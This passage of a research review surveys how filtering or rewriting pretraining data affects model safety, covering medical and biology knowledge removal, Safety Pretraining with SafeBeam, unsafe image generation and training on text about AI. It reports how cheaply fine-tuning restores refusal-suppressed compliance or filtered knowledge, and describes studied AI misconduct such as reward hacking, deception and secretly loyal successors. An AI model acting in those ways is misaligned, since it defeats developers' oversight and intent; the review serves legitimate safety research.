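*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) comes closest to a contrary result. Rathi and Radford removed medical words and passages from the pretraining data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, replacing each token with a placeholder. They then trained the model to refuse health questions and answer other requests. It refused new health questions about twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered text, without refusing other requests notably more often. Removing whole documents instead produced a model that refused ordinary requests almost as often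 as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the toxicity findings. A model that has rarely seen medical vocabulary can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences, and a model needs examples of both to tell them apart. In line with this explanation, their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to train them to discuss one and refuse the other.

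## Harmful web text and images removed, rewritten or tagged

Deleting harmful text also removes chances for a model to learn to respond well to it. *Safety Pretraining*, by a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore uses deletion only as a first step. The team rewrote mildly harmful passages to include explanations and turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals. They also marked harmful text with a tag, which a search procedure can steer the model away from as it writes. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks.

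### Scoring the web for harm

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. Even mild profanity scores 1, and a passing mention of politics or religion can score 2. Slurs or detailed references to crime score 4, and hate speech, threats and instructions for illegal acts score 5.

The team scored the whole corpus with two smaller classifiers and took the higher of their scores. The pair caught 95% of the held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more. Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, caught 10%, and a profanity checker like the one used for the Pile caught 3%. When only scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe, the pair caught 75%.

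This sensitivity also causes false alarms on harmless pages. One model the team tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, with self-harm and radiation exposure as the stated reasons.

Most pages scored 0, so harmful pages were a minority even by this broad standard. This is partly because the web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered to favor educational pages.

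### What replaced the harmful text

An 8-billion-parameter language model rewrote passages scoring 1 to 3 in formats such as textbook chapters, podcasts and conversations between parent and child. The model was prompted to keep the facts, explain why a topic is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. This produced over 100 billion tokens.

Rewriting can lose facts or invent them. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The excerpt in the paper leaves out the year and the place, and it mentions trees that don't appear in the original.

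Passages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other declines, explains why, and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team then had a model turn these dialogues into short articles about their moral point, in the style of an educational website.

For some models, the team also kept harmful text and inserted the tag at 5% of the positions in it, but never in safe text. A search procedure called SafeBeam uses the tag to steer generation. After each new token, it discards the half of the candidate continuations with the highest tag probability and keeps the most probable of the rest. Sam and colleagues later used SafeBeam in their timing study.

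SafeBeam discards the riskier half of the candidate continuations, even when all of them are harmless. It can therefore drop a fluent continuation and keep a clumsier one, which could reduce quality on ordinary requests.

### Attack success before and after fine-tuning on mathematics

After pretraining, every model went through the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school math problems. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that the model complied with, as judged by a classifier.

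| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

A developer who tested only after post-training would have seen almost no difference between these models. Fine-tuning on mathematics then brought the ordinary model back to 88% of its original rate and the safety-pretrained one to 80% of its own. The comparison is rough because the first row uses unfinished text as prompts and the others use direct requests, but it suggests that post-training had mostly suppressed a propensity from pretraining and that a little harmless training could restore it. The paper calls the safety-pretrained model's increase marginal, which understates a rise of 22 percentage points.

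The 8.3% also depends on SafeBeam, and anyone who downloads the model can generate text without it. The paper reports no test of ordinary beam search, so some of the benefit may come from beam search itself rather than from the tag.

After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when tags were added only during post-training, compared with about 8% when they were added in pretraining. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' results on late tags. However, the model with early tags was apparently also trained on the rewritten text and refusals, so the difference can't be attributed to timing alone.

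### Keeping only the safest text

The team also built up the training data in steps and measured attack success after the mathematics each time.

| Training text | Attack success | Change | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, unmodified | 38.8% | | 42.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten passages | 33.6% | −10.2 | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 | not reported |
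| Plus moral lessons | 23.0% | −2.1 | 42.9% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. The team's explanation is that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text it never sees. This is a coverage problem, because deleting the bad responses to harmful requests leaves no recorded responses to them. The model has to extrapolate from the remaining text, where people who ask for something presumably tend to get it. The rewritten passages and refusals supply good actions for those situations.

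The paper credits the moral lessons with the largest gain, but its figures don't support this. The lessons contributed 2.1 points according to the chart, or 5.1 points based on the final rate of 20.0% given in the text. Even 5.1 points is only half the gain from the rewritten passages. The steps were cumulative, though, so the moral lessons might have contributed more if they had been added first.

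Part of the 5-point increase from filtering could be chance, since the paper reports no repeated training runs. The filter also kept only text scoring 0, which removed mild swearing and much discussion of politics as well as hate speech. The team didn't test a filter that removed only text scoring 4 or 5.

None of the steps had much effect on general ability, although scores on some of the tests had little room to fall because the models were so small. On MMLU, for example, they scored 27% to 29%, barely above chance. Safety pretraining also didn't make the model refuse more often when tested on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

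### When to begin

Sam and colleagues, a group that overlaps with this team, studied when to introduce the rewritten text, refusals and tags. They trained three models only on safe text until adding this material 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout, which is equivalent to plain filtering.

Models are generally safest with an immediate start under SafeBeam and a later start under ordinary sampling, but fine-tuning and attacks can change this. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a start at 20% was safest under ordinary sampling, and a start at 60% lost its advantage. Sam and colleagues also tested the models against the automated GCG attack. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than those that started at 0% or never. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

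A developer who can't predict how people will run or modify a model might therefore choose 20%, which did well in most of these tests. Sam and colleagues suggest that a network may learn safety more deeply once its language ability is stable, but did not test this. Each starting point seems to have had only one pretraining run.

The study offers some evidence that rewriting preserves knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model with an immediate start scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for the one trained only on safe text. But *Safety Pretraining* found a small change in the other direction, from 34.6% to 33.0%, when the team added rewritten passages to the filtered text. (The two studies' scores are not on the same footing, so only the differences within each are informative.)

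### Image generators trained without unsafe images

The language-model experiments compare only a few mixtures, so they show little about how behavior changes with the share of harmful training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied this share directly in *No Safe Dose*, using an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters. Their 7.94 million training images came from other image generators. LlavaGuard, an automated judge, marked 1.2% of them as unsafe in nine categories, including nudity, violence and weapons. The researchers removed these images from one model's training data and duplicated them in the data for others.

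Each model produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe output. The last column gives the rate after further training on a small set of attractive, entirely safe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

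On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model had an unsafe rate of about 1%, which may just be the judge's error rate. Removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce image quality.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of one million, where they made up 9.6%, raised the rate of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 26.2%. Training twice as long on a corpus with 0.6% unsafe images raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

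The mixture model from the start of this report helps explain how a 1.2% share of bad training data can lead to 20.6% unsafe outputs. When a prompt describes a naked person, the generator draws on the training data that resembles the prompt, where the bad share is much higher than 1.2%. But the mixture model also predicts no unsafe outputs when the bad share is zero, and 16.6% of outputs from the generator trained on clean data were still unsafe.

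### Where the remaining unsafe images come from

To check whether the filter had missed unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues ran three more judges over the training data and kept only the images that all four classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the clean pool, but unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%.

They also argue that missed images are too rare to matter, since at least two of the three additional judges flagged only 1.0% of the original clean pool. That argument is weaker than it looks, because in their main experiment a share of just 1.2% added 4 points. Missed images could therefore account for the 3-point drop. So could chance, since retraining on the clean pool with five random seeds gave average rates from 14.5% to 19.3%. (The published table repeats its first row as its first column, apparently by mistake, so this range is approximate.)

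Harmful images that the filter missed are a poor explanation for the other 13.6%. LlavaGuard judged both the training data and the outputs, so the generator trained only on images that LlavaGuard had passed and still produced images that LlavaGuard flagged.

Synthetic training images don't explain the floor either. When the researchers rebuilt the clean pool from 1.5 million real web images, removing everything LlavaGuard flagged, unsafe outputs rose to 23.1%, more than the generator trained on unfiltered synthetic images produced. The real pool was smaller, but cutting the synthetic corpus from eight million images to one million had made little difference. Friedrich and colleagues don't explain the increase. A generator may learn more about bodies and injuries from real photographs than from the output of commercial generators, whose developers may have filtered their own data.

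The text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the generator, may also contribute to the floor of unsafe outputs, because the image filter doesn't affect the encoder's own training data. On the clean pool, replacing the standard encoder with one called CLIP gave 14.7% unsafe outputs, and using SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, gave 9.6%. The two share an architecture, so this is the fairest comparison, and it suggests that a safer encoder can remove about a third of the floor.

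Friedrich and colleagues also looked for a single "unsafe" direction in the standard encoder's output by comparing its average output on 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before they removed this direction and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. This rules out one simple way for the encoder to carry unsafe content, but the encoder could still spread it over many directions.

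The remaining explanation, which they favor, is that the generator combines harmless parts into unsafe images. A person, a knife and a red liquid can each appear in safe training images and together make a violent scene. They infer this mainly by elimination, but their results by category also offer some support. Removing the flagged 1.2% reduced unsafe outputs involving nudity by 40% (from 4.5% of all outputs to 2.7%) and those involving violence by only 9% (from 5.5% to 5.0%). This is what one would expect if violent scenes are easy to assemble from harmless parts while nudity is harder to generate without training examples of it.

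But a generator three times as large, which should be better at combining things, had almost the same floor, at 16.3%. The paper doesn't report a more direct test, which would be to remove some of the suspected parts, such as knives, and check whether violent images become rarer.

The rate of unsafe outputs from the generator trained on the clean pool also depends on the judge, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four judges. But all four flagged more unsafe outputs when the training data contained more unsafe images.

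### Fine-tuning on safe images

All four judges rated every one of the about 3,100 fine-tuning images safe, but training on them still raised every model's unsafe rate. The largest increase in the table was 8.7 points, for the generator trained on clean data. Removing the naturally occurring unsafe images had lowered the rate by 4.0 points before fine-tuning, but the difference afterward was only 1.3 points.

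A much shorter run also raised the rate by 8.7 points, which suggests that the increase in the main runs was not simply the result of damaging the generator by showing it each image more than 1,600 times. With SafeCLIP, the short run raised the rate by 9.4 points, to 18.6%, still well below the 24.5% for the standard encoder.

The increase resembles the one in the language models after mathematics training, but the cause is probably different. The language models had learned to refuse during post-training and then partly stopped refusing. The image generator had no refusal training to undo, and it had never seen the flagged images, so fine-tuning can't have restored what the filter removed. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that training on attractive pictures made the generator more capable and realistic, and so better at drawing whatever the prompt described.

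### Removal and good examples

For the image generator, removal reduced unsafe outputs by about a fifth, from 20.6% to 16.6%, and most of that benefit disappeared after fine-tuning. For the language models, strict removal alone seems to have been slightly harmful, while adding good examples to the filtered text lowered attack success from 43.8% to 23.0%. Removal probably works best on behavior a model can learn only from specific examples, and nudity in images may be such a case. Complying with harmful requests is different, because a model can pick up the habit of answering requests from harmless text.

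*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly argues that language models may combine harmless knowledge and skills into unsafe behavior. It proposes inserting short comments on the safety of the preceding text at regular intervals throughout the pretraining corpus. This made models with 1.7 billion parameters better at telling safe text from unsafe.

Adding good examples only partly solves the problem, since the safety-pretrained model still complied with nearly a quarter of harmful requests after some further training on mathematics. The Carnegie Mellon team also added rewritten passages and refusals only to filtered text, so their ablation can't show whether these additions would have worked just as well without filtering.

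## Models pretrained without texts on dangerous biology

If removing training data works best for things a model can learn only from specific examples, it should work well for technical knowledge, since a model can hardly guess the results of a virology experiment. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus filtered to remove texts on dual-use biology, which could be used for medicine or weapons. It used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

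### A keyword list and a classifier

The corpus had 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and 50 billion tokens for midtraining. Half of the midtraining tokens came from more selective sources, such as academic papers. The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subjects. O'Brien and colleagues kept 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in such papers, and flagged every document that contained two or more of them. In the second stage, a small classifier processed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

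In one test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted, probably because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The strong filter, which uses only this list, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents.

The share of unwanted documents was probably much lower than that. When the classifier made the final decision and rejected only documents it rated more likely than not to be unwanted, the two stages removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Dangerous biology was therefore a small minority of this corpus, perhaps a few percent at most.

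Running both filtering stages on the whole corpus added 0.83% to the computation used for training. About half of that went into generating training examples for the classifier. The computation needed for filtering depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model, so the percentage should be even lower for larger models.

### What the filtered models still knew

A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all got the same 32% of the questions right without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions from one version of the test. In a second version, they compute how probable the model finds each answer on its own, without showing it the four options together, and count the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on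 both versions.

| Filter | Multiple choice, without the easy questions | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only in pretraining, both stages in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may come from eliminating bad options, which knowledge of ordinary biology would help with. Further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores equally, by about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

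Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering helps.

The unfiltered model scored only 43%, so a filter had little knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only modestly to save computing power for more experiments. Their results therefore concern models that knew some relevant facts but could not have planned anything dangerous.

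### Retraining on the missing subject

How quickly a model relearns a behavior can help show whether the behavior was absent or only suppressed, because a suppressed skill takes little training to restore. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover skills they had trained a model to hide.

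O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on text about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Before retraining, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards of this kind, which suggests that circuit breaking had left much of the knowledge in place.

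Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The safety-pretrained language models of the previous section, by contrast, became far more compliant after training on school mathematics.

The filter may still not be durable in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same experiment as showing that up to 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' account if the scores rose slowly and caught up only near the end. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50, or 10 GPU-hours, compared with more than 15,000 GPU-hours for the original training.

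O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably manage thousands. They expect getting good data to be harder than training for longer, and note that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Data on truly dangerous subjects should be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much that would slow an attacker down.

Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure of whether a model lacks knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed on the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves that rewriting the weights in a mathematically equivalent form can erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage. This rewriting changes how fast a model learns but not what it outputs. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that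 the knowledge is absent, and testing with a single retraining method can't establish that it is.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. No defense they tried, alone or combined, worked when the models were both retrained and given the abstracts.

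A company that runs its own model could take advantage of this weakness by keeping the dangerous material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. Nobody can enforce this restriction once the weights are public.

Replacing the deleted text worked well in *Safety Pretraining* but not here. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the removed papers with false facts, then added the rewritten papers to midtraining. These slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test but often raised the filtered models' scores elsewhere. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing what a biology answer looks like.

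### Facts and propensities

These results seem to conflict with those in the two previous sections, where removing harmful text sometimes made language models harder to keep safe. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on what the filter is meant to remove. Precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply don't depend on precise information, so a model can acquire them from other text or from a little further training.

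Whether to comply with harmful requests is close to a single yes-or-no choice, or one bit of information, and a few examples can settle it. The answers to 1,000 unrelated four-way questions contain up to 2,000 bits, and someone has to supply all of them if the model can't infer any. A prompt can supply a missing propensity with a few examples of the behavior, but to supply missing knowledge it has to include a document that contains the answer.

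To test the hypothesis, O'Brien and colleagues took two of the finished *Safety Pretraining* models, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for harm, and measured how fully each complied with 250 harmful requests under several kinds of attack. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well.

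This fits the hypothesis, and so does the 4chan experiment. But the biology and compliance models also differ in size, training data and filter, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of behavior. A better test would start from the same corpus, remove a body of facts for one model and a propensity for the other, and retrain both with equal effort.

Some propensities do seem to depend on particular documents. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment with fictitious characters, fine-tuning on a harmless trait brought out a harmful one only in models that had been trained on documents about the character. Filtering out those documents would have prevented this. The harmful trait was a propensity, but its link to the harmless one was an arbitrary fact found only in those documents.

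### Knowledge that came back easily

Models trained on biological sequences instead of prose provide the opposite kind of counterexample, in which filtering fails to remove knowledge durably. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others.

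After 50 steps of fine-tuning on other species in the same genus (a group of closely related species), the model predicted the genome of a held-out species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. Transfer between genera was much weaker. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next letter) by only about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

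Evo 2 contained some of the relevant information before any fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained probes on its internal activations to predict how mutations affect viral proteins, and the probes did about as well as a protein model trained without a data filter like Evo 2's. Because that model also had a different design, the comparison doesn't measure how much information Evo 2's filter removed.

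Maiwald and colleagues provided the missing control by training protein models with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. The effect grew with model size, as the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

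Fine-tuning on the removed families then restored the viral performance. For the largest model, this cost at most about $80 and, by the usual estimate of training compute, took less than 0.5% of the compute used in pretraining. However, the cost rose with model size, and performance on nonviral proteins fell slightly.

Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, and related viruses share much of their sequence. A model trained on the rest of biology therefore already has most of what it needs to model viral proteins, and it learns the rest quickly when trained on the removed data. This suggests that O'Brien and colleagues' distinction is a useful approximation to a more general one, based on how much of the unwanted behavior a model can reconstruct from the remaining data. Isolated facts are hard to reconstruct, but a willingness to answer questions is easy, and regularities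 in nature can be too.

### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves unwanted passages in the rest. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, found that their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in an educational web corpus, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so most of the unflagged documents still contained some.

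Their token filter uses the words on both sides of a token to classify it, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried both masking and removing the medical tokens it marks. With masking, the model reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

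To express the effect in terms of compute, Rathi and Radford asked how little training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. Let C be the compute spent on the filtered model and C′ the compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text. The slowdown is C/C′. Suppose the two losses fall with compute as

L_unfiltered = k · C^(−α) and L_filtered = k′ · C^(−β)

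where k and k′ are constants. Setting the unfiltered loss at C′ equal to the filtered loss at C gives a slowdown proportional to C^(1 − β/α). Rathi and Radford found β to be smaller than α, so the slowdown grows as models get larger. If β were 90% of α, for instance, a thousandfold increase in compute would double it.

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The second figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters and proportionally less training data.

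The more practical tests gave consistent results, though. After instruction tuning, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology and about the same on other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Filtering has to start early to have this effect. Masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through pretraining, so a developer who filters only the midtraining data should expect a much smaller effect.

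They also retrained their models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest model size, document filtering took about 1.5 times as much retraining to undo as RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's representation of a subject. Masking took 3 times as much retraining as RMU, and removal took 13 times as much.

### Suppression during pretraining

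The amount of text behind these ratios can be very small. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus by tokens. Its filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, far fewer than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. However, the targets differ. Much of a medical paper is ordinary prose and stock phrases, so a model can get better at predicting papers without learning many of the facts needed for an exam.

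Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, uses the most medical of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents. The table shows how much medical text each 1-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered one.

| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
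| Document filtering, then RMU after pretraining | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

Suppression seems to last much longer when it happens during pretraining, perhaps because the rest of the network develops around it. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. DETER did little damage to general text prediction, but the model was somewhat worse at biology questions than one trained with document filtering alone.

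But DETER's advantage depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining well after the models had caught up on medical papers, and by the end DETER was no better than token filtering at preventing the models from answering medical exam questions correctly. Even 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

Nobody has yet tested whether these trends continue in models as large as the ones companies now deploy. Rathi and Radford warn that the trends could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of documents it finds with a search tool.

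## Models pretrained with less, or better, text about AI

Unlike text about dangerous biology, which supplies facts, text about AI could give a model a role to play. A language model asked to act as an AI assistant has to predict how such a character behaves, and many stories and articles about AI describe machines that deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. In 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the worry that a model trained on such text may learn to behave the same way. This is usually called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

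As with the image generator, even a small share of bad examples could matter, because the words "You are an AI assistant" direct a model toward text about AI, where such examples may be much more common than in the whole corpus.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an early study from Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. One set of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never does this. Neither set demonstrated the behavior. In the largest model of their main series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as deception, though some weaker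 ones remained.

### Four models that differ in what they read about AI

Hu and colleagues trained finished base models on a concentrated set of documents. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the idea during pretraining. Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data. The models' training data was meant to differ only in its text about AI.

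The first model trained on unfiltered text. The second trained on text from which a keyword filter had removed every document with a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", and every document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Much of this was ordinary writing about machine learning, so the share of undesirable text was smaller than these figures by an unknown amount.

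The other two models were trained on all the web text plus extra documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, film summaries and so on. In each one, an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI misbehaves in one model's documents and behaves well in the other's, and the text explains why it rejected the alternative.

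The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 2,671 main questions from essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. Only the main questions had matching synthetic documents, about 2,800 per question for each kind of behavior, so a model could do well on them by learning what an AI does in each scenario. The textbook questions test whether the model learned anything more general.

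The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the tests after post-training, the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| Text about AI | Main questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Main questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
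| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Extra bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Extra good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked on the textbook questions too. Doing both lowered the base model's rate on the main questions to 4%, but filtering gave no consistent further benefit after post-training. As in *Safety Pretraining*, coverage may be the reason, since a filtered corpus contains little text about what an AI does when misconduct would pay off. (A share of 1% also sounds smaller than it is. It comes to about 5.5 billion tokens, nearly all devoted to the kind of choice that the test asks about.)

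The harm from bad text is less clear in these figures. Guessing would score 50%, and so would always choosing the first option, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to answer by position, so its 45% may partly reflect that tendency rather than an inclination to misbehave. Extra bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the main questions and not at all on the textbook ones.

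### Adding the documents late

The better evidence that bad text teaches bad conduct comes from models that received it near the end of base training. Some got about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents during midtraining only. Others got the same amount in a short extra stage afterward, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data. These are the rates on the main questions:

| Documents | When added | Base model | After post-training |
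|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad | After midtraining | 74% | 43% |
| Good | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good | After midtraining | 1% | 9% |

A rate of 74% is too far above 50% to come from guessing or from a preference for one answer position. The same model chose the misaligned action on 68% of the textbook questions. Adding good examples only in the short final stage worked as well as adding them throughout, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model instead of paying for a new pretraining run.

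Oddly, more bad documents had less effect when spread over the whole of training. That model's rate dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents had not changed. Geodesic found no explanation for this.

### What lasted through further training

All the models went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. The model with good examples kept its advantage, with a rate of 9% compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. However, post-training did not improve that model, and its rate was 13% without the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. Geodesic attributes this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI.

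That mismatch also makes the unfiltered model a weak baseline. With the same prompt, three other models of about this size, Llama-2, OLMo-3 and OLMo-2, scored 19%, 13% and 8% without any of these documents. They differ from Geodesic's models in many ways, but their scores suggest that more thorough conventional training can work about as well on this test as adding the documents.

The surprise was the model with bad examples throughout pretraining, which ended at 21%, better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Geodesic suggests that the bad examples made misconduct easier for post-training to target, much as extra forum text seemed to make toxicity easier to remove. The other models partly fit this explanation. Post-training eliminated 59% of the misaligned choices in that model and roughly 40% in the two that received bad documents late, but only 25% in the unfiltered model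 and 10% in the filtered one. (The prompts before and after post-training were different, so these percentages are rough.)

Still, both models with late bad documents ended up worse than the unfiltered one, so bad examples were not generally helpful. Each model also had only one training run, and the good result came from the model whose rate had already dropped for no known reason, so it could be a quirk of that run.

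Geodesic then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. All of them stayed close to their post-trained rates. This means little for the model with good examples, because post-training had hardly changed its behavior. The more informative result is that the model with bad examples throughout did not return toward 51%. In *Safety Pretraining*, by contrast, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics undid much of what the models had learned in post-training.

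However, no version of the pretraining data consistently protected the models against harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sports, all four models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The good documents also slightly lowered average scores on seven standard tests of ability, from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout and to 47% when they were added late.

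### Objections to the experiment

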